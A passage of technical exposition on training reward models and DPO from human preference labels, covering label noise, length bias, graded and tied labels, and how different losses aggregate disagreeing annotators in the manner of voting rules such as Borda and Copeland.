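The choice of loss matters little when DPO begins because every z is zero, so each loss weights all labels equally. The first step therefore moves the model along the average difference between preferred and rejected responses. Random flips multiply this average by 1 − 2e, which shrinks it but doesn't change its direction. The losses differ only later, when the leads have grown and the model may start to memorize wrong labels.

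Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested much larger datasets in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on those labels with the logistic loss. They used the small models to pick the best of many responses and measured the improvement with the large model. With error-free labels, the improvement grew in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of labels. This growth is slow, since going from 600 labels to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

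Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the error-free ones. The same curve still fitted well, explaining 95% of the variation in improvement for the smallest model, compared with 99% without the noise. These percentages measure how well the curve fits, not how much the noise reduced the improvement. The noise was also the kind that suits the logistic loss best. The labels were drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, so most of the wrong ones fell on pairs that were nearly tied, and clear preferences rarely flipped. Uniform flips at the same rate would have reversed about a third of the clear preferences too.

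### Errors that depend on content

Randomly flipped labels tend to cancel out across many pairs, unlike errors that follow a pattern. If hurried annotators choose the longer response without reading it, their mistakes all train the reward model to score longer responses higher.

Correcting for random flips can make a bias in the labels worse. Suppose hurried annotators choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time because they are rushing. A developer who assumes that 20% of labels are randomly flipped would correct the 60% to 67%, strengthening a preference that should not be there.

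Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, tested several methods on data in which 30% or 50% of the labels favored much longer responses. An AI judge compared the trained models' answers with those of the model before preference training. The results at 50% were as follows:

| Method | Win rate | Average length (tokens) | Answers longer than the earlier model's |
|---|---|---|---|
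| DPO | 35% | 418 | 61% |
| Label smoothing | 29% | 361 | 53% |
| IPO | 43% | 426 | 61% |
| Robust DPO | 58% | 472 | 74% |
| Afzali and colleagues' method | 46% | 352 | 55% |

Robust DPO learned the strongest length bias, as the arithmetic suggests it might. It also had the highest win rate, though the test used only 150 prompts. The win rate is harder to explain. The judge may also have favored long answers, or the correction may have improved the answers in other ways.

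Afzali and colleagues' method needs an extra dataset for each suspected bias. They first train the model on this dataset to show the bias whenever a special marker appears in the prompt. They then train on the main dataset and use the marked version of each prompt to estimate how much of the label the bias explains, so that the model learns mainly from the rest. In a separate test, they reversed labels so that 15% of the data favored harmful responses. The model trained with their method scored 2.94 for harmfulness, compared with 3.67 for DPO and 3.96 for robust DPO.

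Afzali and colleagues treat the recorded preferences as a mixture of a target preference and several biased ones, and list a focus on safety among the possible biases. The same formula would also describe a population in which most people want one thing and a minority wants another, so someone must decide in advance what counts as a bias.

### When the "errors" are a minority's views

In the necklace example, seven people always prefer the short answer and three always prefer the long one. The short answer would get the same 70% share if everyone preferred it but 30% of the labels were flipped. If a developer sets e to 0.3, robust DPO corrects the share to (0.7 − 0.3)/0.4, which is 100%. The target then no longer reflects the three people's preference, and the best gap becomes infinite. Cross-validation may not prevent this, because the held-out labels contain the same 30% of dissent.

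The sigmoid loss has the same result without any estimate of e, since its best gap is infinite for every majority. Guaranteeing that flips won't affect the scores has this drawback because if flipping 30% of the labels can't change the outcome, a sincere minority of 30% can't change it either.

Some methods go further and remove suspect labels. Fujisawa and colleagues flag labels to which their trained model gives a low probability, and report that deleting them from HH improved several training methods. They assume that a model of the correct data would give wrong labels a probability near zero. But a model that has learned to strongly favor short answers will also give a low probability to every label from the three people who want long ones. After those labels are deleted, the dataset shows no disagreement about length.

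In the theory of noise tolerance, Ghosh and colleagues suggest that when the same example can have either label, one can define the more probable label as correct and the other as noise. This is reasonable for a blurred photograph of a digit, but for preferences it means treating anyone who disagrees with the majority as mistaken.

Records of who gave each label can help distinguish random flips from real disagreement, because random flips usually come from a different set of people each time. If ten people all prefer short answers but each has a 30% flip rate, the chance that the three who dissented on one pair, and nobody else, dissent on the next is about 1 in 450, whereas three people who really prefer long answers will dissent together every time.

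Developers can also estimate e by asking people the same question more than once, but this tends to overestimate it because people also switch answers when they are nearly indifferent. If the estimate is 5%, the correction only changes the necklace vote from 70% to 72%, and the preferences of people who wanted the long answer still count.

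## Degrees of preference, ties and direct comparisons of the losses

The noise experiments compared the losses on labels that researchers had deliberately corrupted. With ordinary labels, the choice of loss may make little difference, and a developer might gain more by asking annotators for more than which response they prefer.

### The same labels under different losses

In 2024, Tang and colleagues put DPO, IPO and the hinge loss of SLiC-HF into one family. All three raise the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, and they differ only in the function that turns β times that rise into a loss. They compared these functions and three others from older work on classification. They trained on summaries with human preference labels and used a preference model with 11 billion parameters to judge the results.

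The researchers tried many values of β for each loss. At regular intervals they recorded how far the model had drifted from its starting point and how often the judge preferred its summaries to those of a fixed opponent. Under every loss, the win rate rose as the model drifted and later fell as it over-optimized. The peaks were about equally high and came after about the same amount of drift, but the best β was around 1 for the squared loss and nearer 10 for most of the others.

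Part of the reason is that β means something different under each loss. While the leads are small, the slope of the curve at zero pushes the two responses apart and its curvature holds them back. Curvature divided by slope is 1 for the squared loss and ½ for the logistic loss, so the logistic loss needs a β of 2 to behave, early in training, like the squared loss with a β of 1. Someone who compared the two at the same β would partly be comparing weak regularization with strong. (The hinge loss is straight at zero, so this argument doesn't cover it.)

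In a second test, a different language model judged 2,000 summaries. The losses again did about equally well, and choosing the right β mattered more than choosing the loss. These results come from one task with AI judges, but they suggest that tuning removes much of the difference between the losses.

### Whether a reward model needs probabilities at all

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank responses in the right order. A developer who uses the scores to pick the best of many responses will pick the same one under any increasing transformation of the true reward. They call this goal order consistency. It requires a weaker assumption about annotators than the Bradley-Terry model makes, namely that their labels become more reliable as the true difference in quality grows.

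A reward model that agrees with the labels should then mostly agree with the true order too. Sun and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind, but it requires very accurate labels. If annotators are right at least 97.4% of the time on every pair and the reward model agrees with 99.5% of their labels, the theorem guarantees only that the model orders at least 70% of pairs correctly. Real preference labels are much noisier, so the evidence for the idea comes mainly from experiments.

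Their alternative to the Bradley-Terry model is an ordinary classifier. It labels every preferred response a winner and every rejected one a loser, ignoring the pairing, and uses the predicted log-odds of winning as the score. In the necklace example, the short answer wins seven times out of ten and gets a score of 0.85, while the long one gets −0.85. The gap is 1.69, twice the Bradley-Terry gap, but the order is the same. The classifier's weakness is that it doesn't account for the quality of the competing response, so a good answer that lost to an excellent one counts as a loser.

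Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 training runs, using six language models and two datasets. Other reward models supplied the preference labels, with error rates between 5% and 38%. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the error rate rose, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

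The simulated annotators made mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, with the chance of a correct label given by a logistic function of the true difference. A false assumption therefore doesn't explain why the Bradley-Terry models did worse. More likely, the classifiers were easier to fit to noisy data. The test also suited the argument for order consistency, because picking the best of 500 responses uses only their order, whereas reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the scores. Sun and colleagues didn't try the hinge loss, so the test provides little evidence about it.

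Changing which answers the annotators compared also had a substantial effect. Two random answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, so the label is close to random. In one of Sun and colleagues' calculations, doubling the spread in quality raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%. Comparing answers to different prompts increased the spread and improved the reward models, most of all when the answers to each prompt were very similar. Such comparisons, for example between a poem and a tax calculation, may be harder for people than for a reward model.

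### Adding a margin or multiplying the loss

Developers can also get more out of each comparison by asking how much better the preferred response is. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had three to five annotators compare each pair and say whether one response was slightly better (recorded as 1), better (2) or much better (3). They tried two ways of putting this strength, m, into the logistic loss:

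- margin loss: log(1 + exp(−(z − m)))
- scaled loss: m × log(1 + exp(−z))

The first comes from Meta's Llama 2 and uses the idea of a required lead from max-margin training, though the logistic curve makes the requirement soft. The second has the same effect as repeating a "much better" label three times.

Suppose the reward model already scores the preferred response 2 points above the rejected one in two pairs, one labeled "slightly better" and the other "much better". As before, the pull is the size of the loss's slope.

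| Loss | Slightly better: loss | Slightly better: pull | Much better: loss | Much better: pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Margin | 0.31 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| Scaled | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Here the margin loss reacts more strongly, because a lead of 2 falls short of the required 3. The scaled loss is the stronger one when the model is badly wrong. At z = −5, the margin loss has a pull close to 1 for both labels, while the scaled loss still pulls three times as hard on the "much better" one.

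This matters when annotators disagree. Suppose the seven people who prefer the short necklace answer find it slightly better, and the three who prefer the long one find it much better. The scaled loss gives the short answer a total weight of seven and the long answer nine, so the long answer comes out ahead by 0.25. The margin loss puts the short answer ahead by 1.31, which is more than the 0.85 under the plain loss. The three labels already had nearly the strongest pull the logistic loss allows, so a margin of 3 adds little to their pull, while a margin of 1 adds a good deal to the pull of the other seven. A developer who wants strong preferences to count for more therefore can't rely on a margin.

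Wang and colleagues removed most such conflicts from their own data. They averaged the three most similar labels on each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart, and dropped the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Agreement between annotators, measured by a weighted kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.88.

Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on the remaining data and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The models trained with the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7. When training started from a model that had learned to predict helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7 for the plain loss, 93.0 for the margin loss and 93.7 for the scaled loss. The scaled loss scored highest both times, but the gaps are small, and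 the team chose which version of each model to report by its RewardBench score.

The differences between the losses nearly disappeared when they were used to train chatbots. DPO versions of the plain, margin and scaled losses scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a benchmark with an AI judge, where the margin of error was almost 3 points. A chatbot trained by reinforcement learning on the best reward model scored 85.0. Its answers were nearly 50% longer than those of the DPO models, which may have raised its score, but the training method still mattered far more here than the loss.

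### Learning the boundaries between grades

Both formulas depend on the hand-picked numbers 1, 2 and 3, but "much better" may not mean three times as much as "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories such as star ratings, to learn the boundaries between grades from the data.

Let d be the first response's score minus the second's. With seven possible grades, from "much worse" through "tie" to "much better", six thresholds cut the line of possible differences into seven intervals. The model assumes that an annotator perceives d plus some logistic noise and reports the interval in which the result falls. The probability of a grade is then

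1/(1 + exp(−(upper threshold − d))) − 1/(1 + exp(−(lower threshold − d))).

Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and d is 1. "Slightly better" covers the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, so its probability is 62% − 38%, or about 24%. The probability of a tie is about 20%, and the probability that the annotator prefers the second response is 18%. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to make the recorded grades as probable as possible. With only two grades and one threshold at zero, this model would be the Bradley-Terry model.

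The same grades and thresholds can also define a max-margin loss. A label of "slightly better" requires d to be above the four lower thresholds and below the two upper ones. The all-threshold loss adds up a penalty for each of these six requirements, so the total is larger when d is several grades off than when it just misses. This loss needs no assumption about how annotators choose a grade. The penalty can be a hinge, but Afsharrad and colleagues used a logistic curve, so their experiments compare a likelihood with a margin-style loss, not with the hinge loss.

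They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two datasets with seven grades, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. The table gives the three models' average accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a similar benchmark. "Mirrored" thresholds are symmetric around zero, while "free" ones only have to stay in order. The soft-label loss replaces each grade with a fixed probability.

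| Loss | HelpSteer2, RewardBench | HelpSteer2, RM-Bench | HelpSteer3, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, mirrored | 79.7% | 64.5% | 77.3% | 63.1% |
| Likelihood, free | 78.4% | 59.0% | 71.8% | 61.2% |
| All-threshold, free | 79.8% | 62.4% | 70.8% | 58.9% |
| Margin | 77.3% | 63.0% | 73.5% | 62.6% |
| Scaled | 77.9% | 61.9% | 75.6% | 62.1% |
| Soft label | 74.1% | 58.3% | 73.5% | 61.4% |

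The likelihood loss with mirrored thresholds did best overall, but Afsharrad and colleagues tried the all-threshold loss only with free thresholds, so the fair comparison is between the second and third rows. Neither loss was consistently better. On both benchmarks, the all-threshold loss was better for all three models after training on HelpSteer2, and the likelihood loss was better for all three after training on HelpSteer3. Mirroring the thresholds usually made more difference than switching losses.

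Each figure also comes from a single training run per model, and such runs seem to vary by several points. In a separate test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved a share of the grades one step up or down at random before training. RewardBench accuracy was 84.3% with no grades moved, 80.8% with three quarters moved and 84.6% with all of them moved. Moving every grade is unlikely to help, so most of that spread is probably luck, and it is as large as many of the gaps in the table. (The all-threshold loss may also have had a handicap. The printed formula gives ties and "slightly better" the same interval. This is probably a slip in numbering the thresholds, but the results would understate the method if the code shared it.)

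The grades seem to have helped. A plain Bradley-Terry model that ignored them made 433 errors on RewardBench, while a likelihood model with mirrored thresholds made 282. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average error shrank by 87%, from 3.83 points to 0.50, but this is harder to interpret because halving every score would halve the size of the errors without correcting any. The likelihood model's scores are probably smaller because it needs a penalty on large thresholds to stop scores and thresholds from growing together without limit.

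It also matters when the model is given the grades. On 448 held-out pairs, the likelihood model predicted the grade to within one step 73% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to the scores of reward models already trained with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses, and the best of these was within one step 49% of the time.

### Reading a grade as a vote share

Soft labels keep the Bradley-Terry model but replace the winner of each pair with a number Z between 0 and 1. The loss for the pair is the average loss over a vote in which a share Z prefers the first response. With the logistic loss, a soft label of 0.75 therefore gives the lowest loss at a score gap of 1.10. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) justify soft labels in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* by assuming that, for any pair, the average label annotators would give equals the vote share. Because the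 loss is linear in Z, its average is then the same whether annotators choose from two, three or five grades. This holds for both the hinge loss and the logistic loss.

Finer grades help because each label is less random. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response. A win-or-lose label is 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, so its variance is 0.16. If annotators can also answer 0.5 for a tie, the labels can average 0.8 with 60% ones and 40% ties, and the variance falls to 0.06. With steps of 0.25, it can fall to 0.01. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that finer labels never make it easier for a reward model to fit pure noise and usually make it harder.

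To make the assumption hold, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This changes the question from what an annotator prefers to what other people prefer. It also conflates how many people prefer a response with how strongly they prefer it, and the two can differ. Nearly everyone would prefer the long necklace answer without the spelling mistake, but only slightly. The label should be 0.9 or more if it represents a vote share, but the grade "slightly better" would set it to 0.75. The grade may well be more useful to a developer who wants scores to reflect quality, because the Bradley-Terry model exaggerates a small but obvious difference when the vote is nearly unanimous.

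Liu and colleagues tested graded labels with both losses. A large reward model supplied a vote share for each pair, from which they drew labels that satisfied their assumption. They then trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and measured its accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels | Logistic loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| Win or lose | 76.7% | 75.8% |
| Three grades | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 76.6% |
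| Exact vote share | 81.9% | 78.0% |

With win-or-lose labels, the choice of loss changed accuracy by less than one point. Going from two grades to five added more than four points under the logistic loss but less than one under the hinge loss. Liu and colleagues suspect that the hinge loss did worse because they tried too few values for its margin, only four, and because only some of the pairs affect the result. Another reason is that the best hinge gap is the same for every majority, and therefore for both "slightly better" and "much better".

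Accuracy on new pairs similar to the training data was between 93% and 94% in every case, so the benefit appeared only on pairs unlike the training data. The labels were simulated to fit the theory. Real annotators may use "slightly better" in ways that don't average out to a vote share, and the soft-label loss did poorly on human grades in three of the four columns of Afsharrad and colleagues' results.

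### Fitting the votes and writing good answers

Another way to use a soft label in DPO is geometric averaging. It replaces the probability of each response in the loss with a weighted geometric mean of the two responses' probabilities, where the weights are p and 1 − p and p is the soft label. In the logarithm, this multiplies the reward difference by 2p − 1:

log(1 + exp(−(2p − 1)z)).

For p = 0.7 the factor is 0.4, and for p = 0.5 it is zero, so an evenly divided pair has no effect on training. At z = 0 the geometric loss has the same gradient as the ordinary soft-label loss. For p = 0.7, the ordinary loss stops widening the gap at 0.85, where the model predicts a 70% vote. The geometric loss keeps widening it past the point where the prediction matches the vote share, though more gently than it would after a unanimous vote.

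That may not be a drawback. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that fitting the distribution of preferences more closely did not improve the text. A chatbot that reproduces a 70–30 split in preferences will give the less popular answer fairly often, and a judge who compares single answers will mark it down for that.

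An experiment by Liu and colleagues on ties points the same way for reward models. They trained on 32,768 pairs and varied how many were ties, with a soft label of 0.5. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters gave these results:

| Share of ties | Logistic loss against the true vote shares | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.48 | 83.2% |
| 25% | 0.60 | 84.9% |
| 50% | 0.58 | 82.8% |
| 75% | 0.61 | 82.4% |
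| 100% | 0.69 | 49.3% |

The model trained without ties predicted probabilities very poorly, with a loss higher than the 0.69 it would have reached by predicting 50% for every pair. Yet it ordered the RewardBench pairs about as well as the models trained on 50% or 75% ties, whose probabilities were far better. This improvement matters to developers who read the scores as vote shares, though those who need only the order could ignore it.

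### What to do with a tie

Many developers avoid ties. Wang and colleagues gave annotators no tie option so that they would look harder at small differences. According to Liu and colleagues, the Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference but merged the top two and trained only on those.

Ties were surprisingly useful in the experiment above. Replacing three quarters of the decisive labels with ties lowered the Gemma model's RewardBench score by less than one point and raised a Llama model's by about one. Ties alone aren't enough to train a model, because a model that gives every response the same score fits them perfectly.

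A tie has the same effect as an evenly split vote. Under the logistic loss, a tie pulls the two scores together. Under the hinge loss, it has no effect until one response's score leads by more than the margin. This makes sense if labels are treated as constraints, since a tie gives no order to enforce.

Rao and Kupper's 1967 model gives ties their own probability. It adds a parameter λ to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the first response wins with probability u/(u + λv), where u and v are the exponentials of the two responses' scores. There are no ties when λ is 1, and they become more common as λ grows. Liu and colleagues object that developers would have to tune λ and that five grades would need several such parameters. Ordinal regression addresses both objections, since the thresholds between grades can be learned during training, as Afsharrad and colleagues do for any number of grades.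 Rao and Kupper's model is the special case of ordinal regression with three grades and thresholds at plus and minus log λ.

Liu and colleagues also argue that a reward model does not need to predict ties, since training a chatbot requires only a score. But a soft label of 0.5 can come from ten annotators who all say "tie" or from five who find one response much better and five who find the other much better. The soft-label loss treats these two pairs identically, so, like anonymous win-or-lose labels, it does not distinguish a population whose members are each undecided from one whose members disagree with each other.

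## How the loss decides between majority and minority

When people disagree, a single trained score can't match everyone's preferences, so training amounts to holding a vote. The responses are the candidates, each preference label is a ballot comparing two of them, and the order of the trained scores is the result. The loss and anything developers do to the labels before training are part of the counting rule. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers apply such a rule even when they mean to stay neutral.

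Suppose annotators compare three replies to the user mentioned earlier who is struggling with a loss. Reply A draws on religious faith, B is secular, and C is a clumsier secular reply. 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. So 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. (*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern, with five people choosing between three colors.)

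A majority of annotators prefer A to each of the two alternatives. But if annotators compare all three pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry model gives B the highest score.

### Why Bradley-Terry training follows the Borda rule

The Borda rule ranks options by their average vote share against the others. B wins with an average of 70% (40% against A and 100% against C), ahead of A at 60% and C at 20%.

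Bradley-Terry training ranks responses in the same order as the Borda rule if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the model can give each response any score, and the loss has a finite minimum. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation of the proof to Zermelo's work on chess players. Siththaranjan and colleagues extended the result to annotators who differ in ways the model can't observe.

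Write r(y) for the score of response y, P(y, w) for the share of annotators who prefer y to w, and σ for the logistic function. As before, the slope of the average logistic loss on a single pair is the predicted vote share minus the actual one. Changing r(y) affects every pair that contains y, so at the minimum these differences must add up to zero:

sum over rivals w of σ(r(y) − r(w)) = sum over rivals w of P(y, w).

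The right-hand side is y's average vote share times its number of rivals. It remains to show that a response with a larger right-hand side also has a higher score. Add ½ to both sides, as if y had also tied with itself. The left-hand side is now F(r(y)), where

F(t) = sum over all responses w of σ(t − r(w)).

This function is the same for every response and increases with t, so one response scores higher than another exactly when its average vote share is higher.

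The trained scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. With these scores, the model predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B and 78% prefer A to C. These add up to 120%, the same total as the actual 60% and 60%. B's predicted shares of 58% and 82% add up to 140%, like the actual 40% and 100%. The model matches every total but wrongly predicts that most people prefer B to A. If a chatbot starts out equally likely to give either reply, then with β = 0.1 the optimal policy gives B about 21 times as often as A.

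The result also depends on how often developers ask about each pair. If annotators compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared the other pairs, A would come out ahead.

### Taking a majority vote first

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects reduce the labels on each pair to the majority's choice before training and treat the dissent as noise. Every vote share is then 100% or 0%, so a response's total is the number of head-to-head contests it wins. Ranking by that number is the Copeland rule, which puts A first with two wins, B second with one and C last with none.

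When pairs are unanimous and in a consistent order, the logistic loss again has no finite minimum. The proof still works with a small penalty on the squared scores, because the penalty only adds another increasing function of r(y) to the left-hand side.

The table shows what each loss does with the three replies. The scores are relative to C.

| Labels | Loss | Scores for A, B and C | First place |
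|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Logistic | 1.24, 1.55, 0 | B |
| Everyone's | Squared | 0.53, 0.67, 0 | B |
| Everyone's | Hinge | 1, 1, 0 | A and B tie |
| Majority's only | Logistic | In the order A, B, C, with gaps that grow without limit | A |
| Majority's only | Hinge | 2, 1, 0 | A |

Training with the hinge loss on everyone's labels gives A and B equal scores, as in the earlier example with 51% majorities, because A's lead over C has already reached the margin.

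Changing the loss from logistic to hinge turns a win for B into a tie. Taking a majority vote first makes A the winner under both losses. A team could therefore debate which loss to use when an earlier step in its data preparation, perhaps done by a vendor, has already determined the winner.

When the majorities form no cycle, some set of scores satisfies every label, so the hinge loss agrees with the Copeland rule. When three majorities form a cycle, the logistic loss gives the responses equal scores, while the hinge loss has many equally good solutions that rank them in different orders.

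When each pair has only one label, that label is the majority. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a 2025 proof that reward training follows the majority on every pair in this case. But each label comes from one person, who may disagree with most of the population. If a different annotator labels each pair of replies, A comes first 36% of the time, B comes first 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 24% of the time. If the reward model pools single labels from similar prompts, as described earlier, it follows the Borda rule again.

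### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

Ge and colleagues judge counting rules by two requirements. Pareto optimality requires the model to rank one response above another if everyone prefers the first. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists.

When the model can give each response any score, Bradley-Terry training is Pareto optimal, meaning that if everyone prefers Y to Z, the model scores Y higher. Anyone who prefers Z to a third response also prefers Y to it, so Y's vote share against each other response is at least as high as Z's. Y also gets every vote against Z, so its average vote share is higher. But this training isn't pairwise majority consistent. The model puts B first even though the ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair of responses.

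In real reward models, training can't set each score independently. Ge and colleagues study linear rewards, where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as when developers train only the last layer of a network. They prove that the logistic and hinge losses can then violate both requirements, even if each annotator's ranking fits some set of weights.

For example, suppose 60% of annotators care only about accuracy and 40% care only about brevity. They compare every pair of four responses, and the model learns two weights, one applied to each point of accuracy and one to each word. The scores are relative to D.

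| Response | Accuracy (out of 100) | Words | Score, logistic loss | Score, hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 41 | 49 | −0.003 | −0.05 |
| F | 50 | 80 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| G | 90 | 100 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

E is more accurate and shorter than D, so everyone prefers it, but both models score it lower. Both have learned to reward extra words, though nobody wants them. The logistic model adds about twice as much to the score for an extra word as for a point of accuracy, and the hinge model lowers the score as accuracy rises.

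The pairs that people dispute cause this. In each of them, the more accurate response is also the longer one and wins by 60 to 40, so the loss is lowest when the winner's score leads by about the same amount in every pair. From D to F to G, accuracy rises by 10 points and then by 40, while length rises by 30 words and then by 20. Length spaces the responses more evenly, so it fits these scores better than accuracy does. D and E differ so little that putting them in the right order would barely lower the loss.

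The mistake on E is tiny, but the weights apply to new responses too. A response 20 points more accurate and 20 words shorter than D would also score below D, and a chatbot trained on these scores would learn to pad its answers.

The proof by Ge and colleagues uses the same geometry. They place three responses at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), and let two groups rank them in opposite orders. With the logistic loss, the best weights for these disputed pairs count only the first coordinate. Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each response. The copy of (0, 0) is slightly lower on the first coordinate and higher by an even smaller amount on the second. The minority prefers this copy because it likes a lower first coordinate. The majority also prefers it, because it cares so much about the second coordinate that the small increase there outweighs the decrease on the first. But the copies are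 too close to the originals to change the weights much, so the trained weights still depend almost entirely on the first coordinate and score the copy of (0, 0) below the original.

Taking a majority vote before training fixes part of this problem. In the four-response example, every remaining label favors the more accurate response, so a model that scores responses only on accuracy satisfies them all. Ge and colleagues prove that training on majority labels is pairwise majority consistent whenever a linear model can produce the majority's ranking. But they prove that with linear rewards, no rule that uses only the majorities can guarantee Pareto optimality.

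That proof uses nine responses, one of which beats each of the other eight head to head. This response lies so close to the middle of the others that no choice of weights ranks it first, so the model has to rank another response above it. Whichever response that is, Ge and colleagues can construct a population with the same majorities in which everyone prefers the middle response to it. It is impossible to tell from the majorities alone which population the labels came from.

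The paper's method builds the ranking from the top down. For each place, it chooses among the responses that some set of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and takes the one with the most head-to-head wins. This satisfies both requirements, but it relies on knowing which preferences are unanimous and on every annotator's ranking fitting a linear model.

### More flexible models and better-spread data

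Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that a more flexible reward model doesn't solve the problem, at least for some simple kinds of model. They treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, partly because a few principles will agree on a pair more often than many people will. They prove that training can reverse a unanimous preference even when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, or the output of a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitable limits on its parameters.

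The failure is harder to construct for more flexible models. For polynomials of degree d, Hollender and Kraiczy's counterexample uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear model and 112 for degree 10. But a chatbot can write far more than 112 responses, and they conjecture that deeper networks and transformers fail too.

These theorems cover smooth losses whose graphs are curved everywhere, which includes the logistic loss but not the hinge loss. For the hinge loss, the evidence still comes from Ge and colleagues' theorem on linear rewards.

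Better data can restore Pareto optimality. Each comparison has a direction in feature space, from one response to the other, and a size, the distance between them. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear training never reverses a unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions evenly, they are the same size, and at least two annotators have different tastes. As stated, the theorem covers losses with straight stretches but not corners, so it doesn't cover the hinge loss either.

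When the data is spread this evenly and the overall size of the model's weights is fixed, an annotator's loss depends only on the angle between the model's weights and their own. If the model's weights opposed a change that everyone likes, turning them toward that change in the right way would reduce their angle to every annotator's weights. Everyone's loss would fall, so the original weights can't have been the best ones. Length can't become a convenient proxy in such data, because the comparisons don't favor any direction.

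Real comparisons are never spread this evenly, and Hollender and Kraiczy show that evenly spread directions aren't enough if the feature differences vary in size. Developers can rescale the differences to the same size. In the four-response example, this alone makes logistic training rank E above D, because the small difference between them now counts as much as any other. Covering the directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting the data or collecting more.

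Even in this ideal setting, training with the logistic loss can violate pairwise majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault. If 51% of annotators share one set of weights and 49% share another, a model must adopt the first set entirely to satisfy the requirement. If 2% of annotators switched to the second set, the model would have to switch too. A model between the two may serve people better.

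Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, try to make violations rarer rather than rule them out. They add a separate correction to each response's linear score, then look for the smallest corrections that rightly order every unanimous pair and the majority pairs left after removing enough of them to break any cycles. These corrections don't help with new responses, so a further version also penalizes the linear score with a hinge loss on majority labels, max(0, η − z) for each pair, where η is a small margin.

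The test of the new method used data from the Habermas Machine project, in which people in groups of five each ranked four statements written by a language model. With 500 groups, the method's linear score contradicted 1.4% of the unanimous and majority preferences, compared with 17.5% for a linear Bradley-Terry model. For unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 0.4% and 2.2%. The test favors the new method, which is trained on the same majorities it is judged on, while the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss fits everyone's vote shares. A comparison with a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels would have shown how much of the gain came from the method itself.

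### Whether the hinge loss is a Borda rule too

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) lists both the logistic and the hinge loss as "Borda-like scoring". This is right for the logistic loss with free scores, but not for the hinge loss, which gives A and B the same score in the three-reply example even though B's average vote share is ten points higher.

The proof of the Borda result works because the slope of the logistic loss on each pair is the predicted vote share minus the actual one, so the actual shares add up. The squared loss has a similar slope, so it also puts B first. Under the hinge loss, the effect of a vote share depends on the gap between the two scores. If the gap is less than 1, the slope depends on the majority's lead over the minority, which changes by two points when the vote share changes by one. If the gap is larger than 1, the slope depends only on the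 share of dissenters, which changes by one point. Votes between closely scored responses therefore count twice as much as votes between distant ones, and no simple average of vote shares gives the result.

*Differential Voting* also says that both losses satisfy Pareto optimality, which seems to contradict Ge and colleagues. For the logistic loss, both claims are true because they concern different models. The loss preserves unanimous preferences when each response's score can be set independently, but it can reverse them when the scores are linear in fixed features.

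When each response's score can be set freely, minimizing the hinge loss never reverses a unanimous preference, but it can give both responses the same score. Suppose there are six responses and everyone prefers Y to Z. 70% of people rank both above the other four, 30% rank both below them, and people are evenly split on the order of those four. Minimizing the hinge loss then gives Y and Z the same score, 1 point above the rest. Raising Y's score by a small amount t would reduce the loss by t on the comparison with Z but increase it by 0.3t on each comparison with the other four, or 1.2t across the four.

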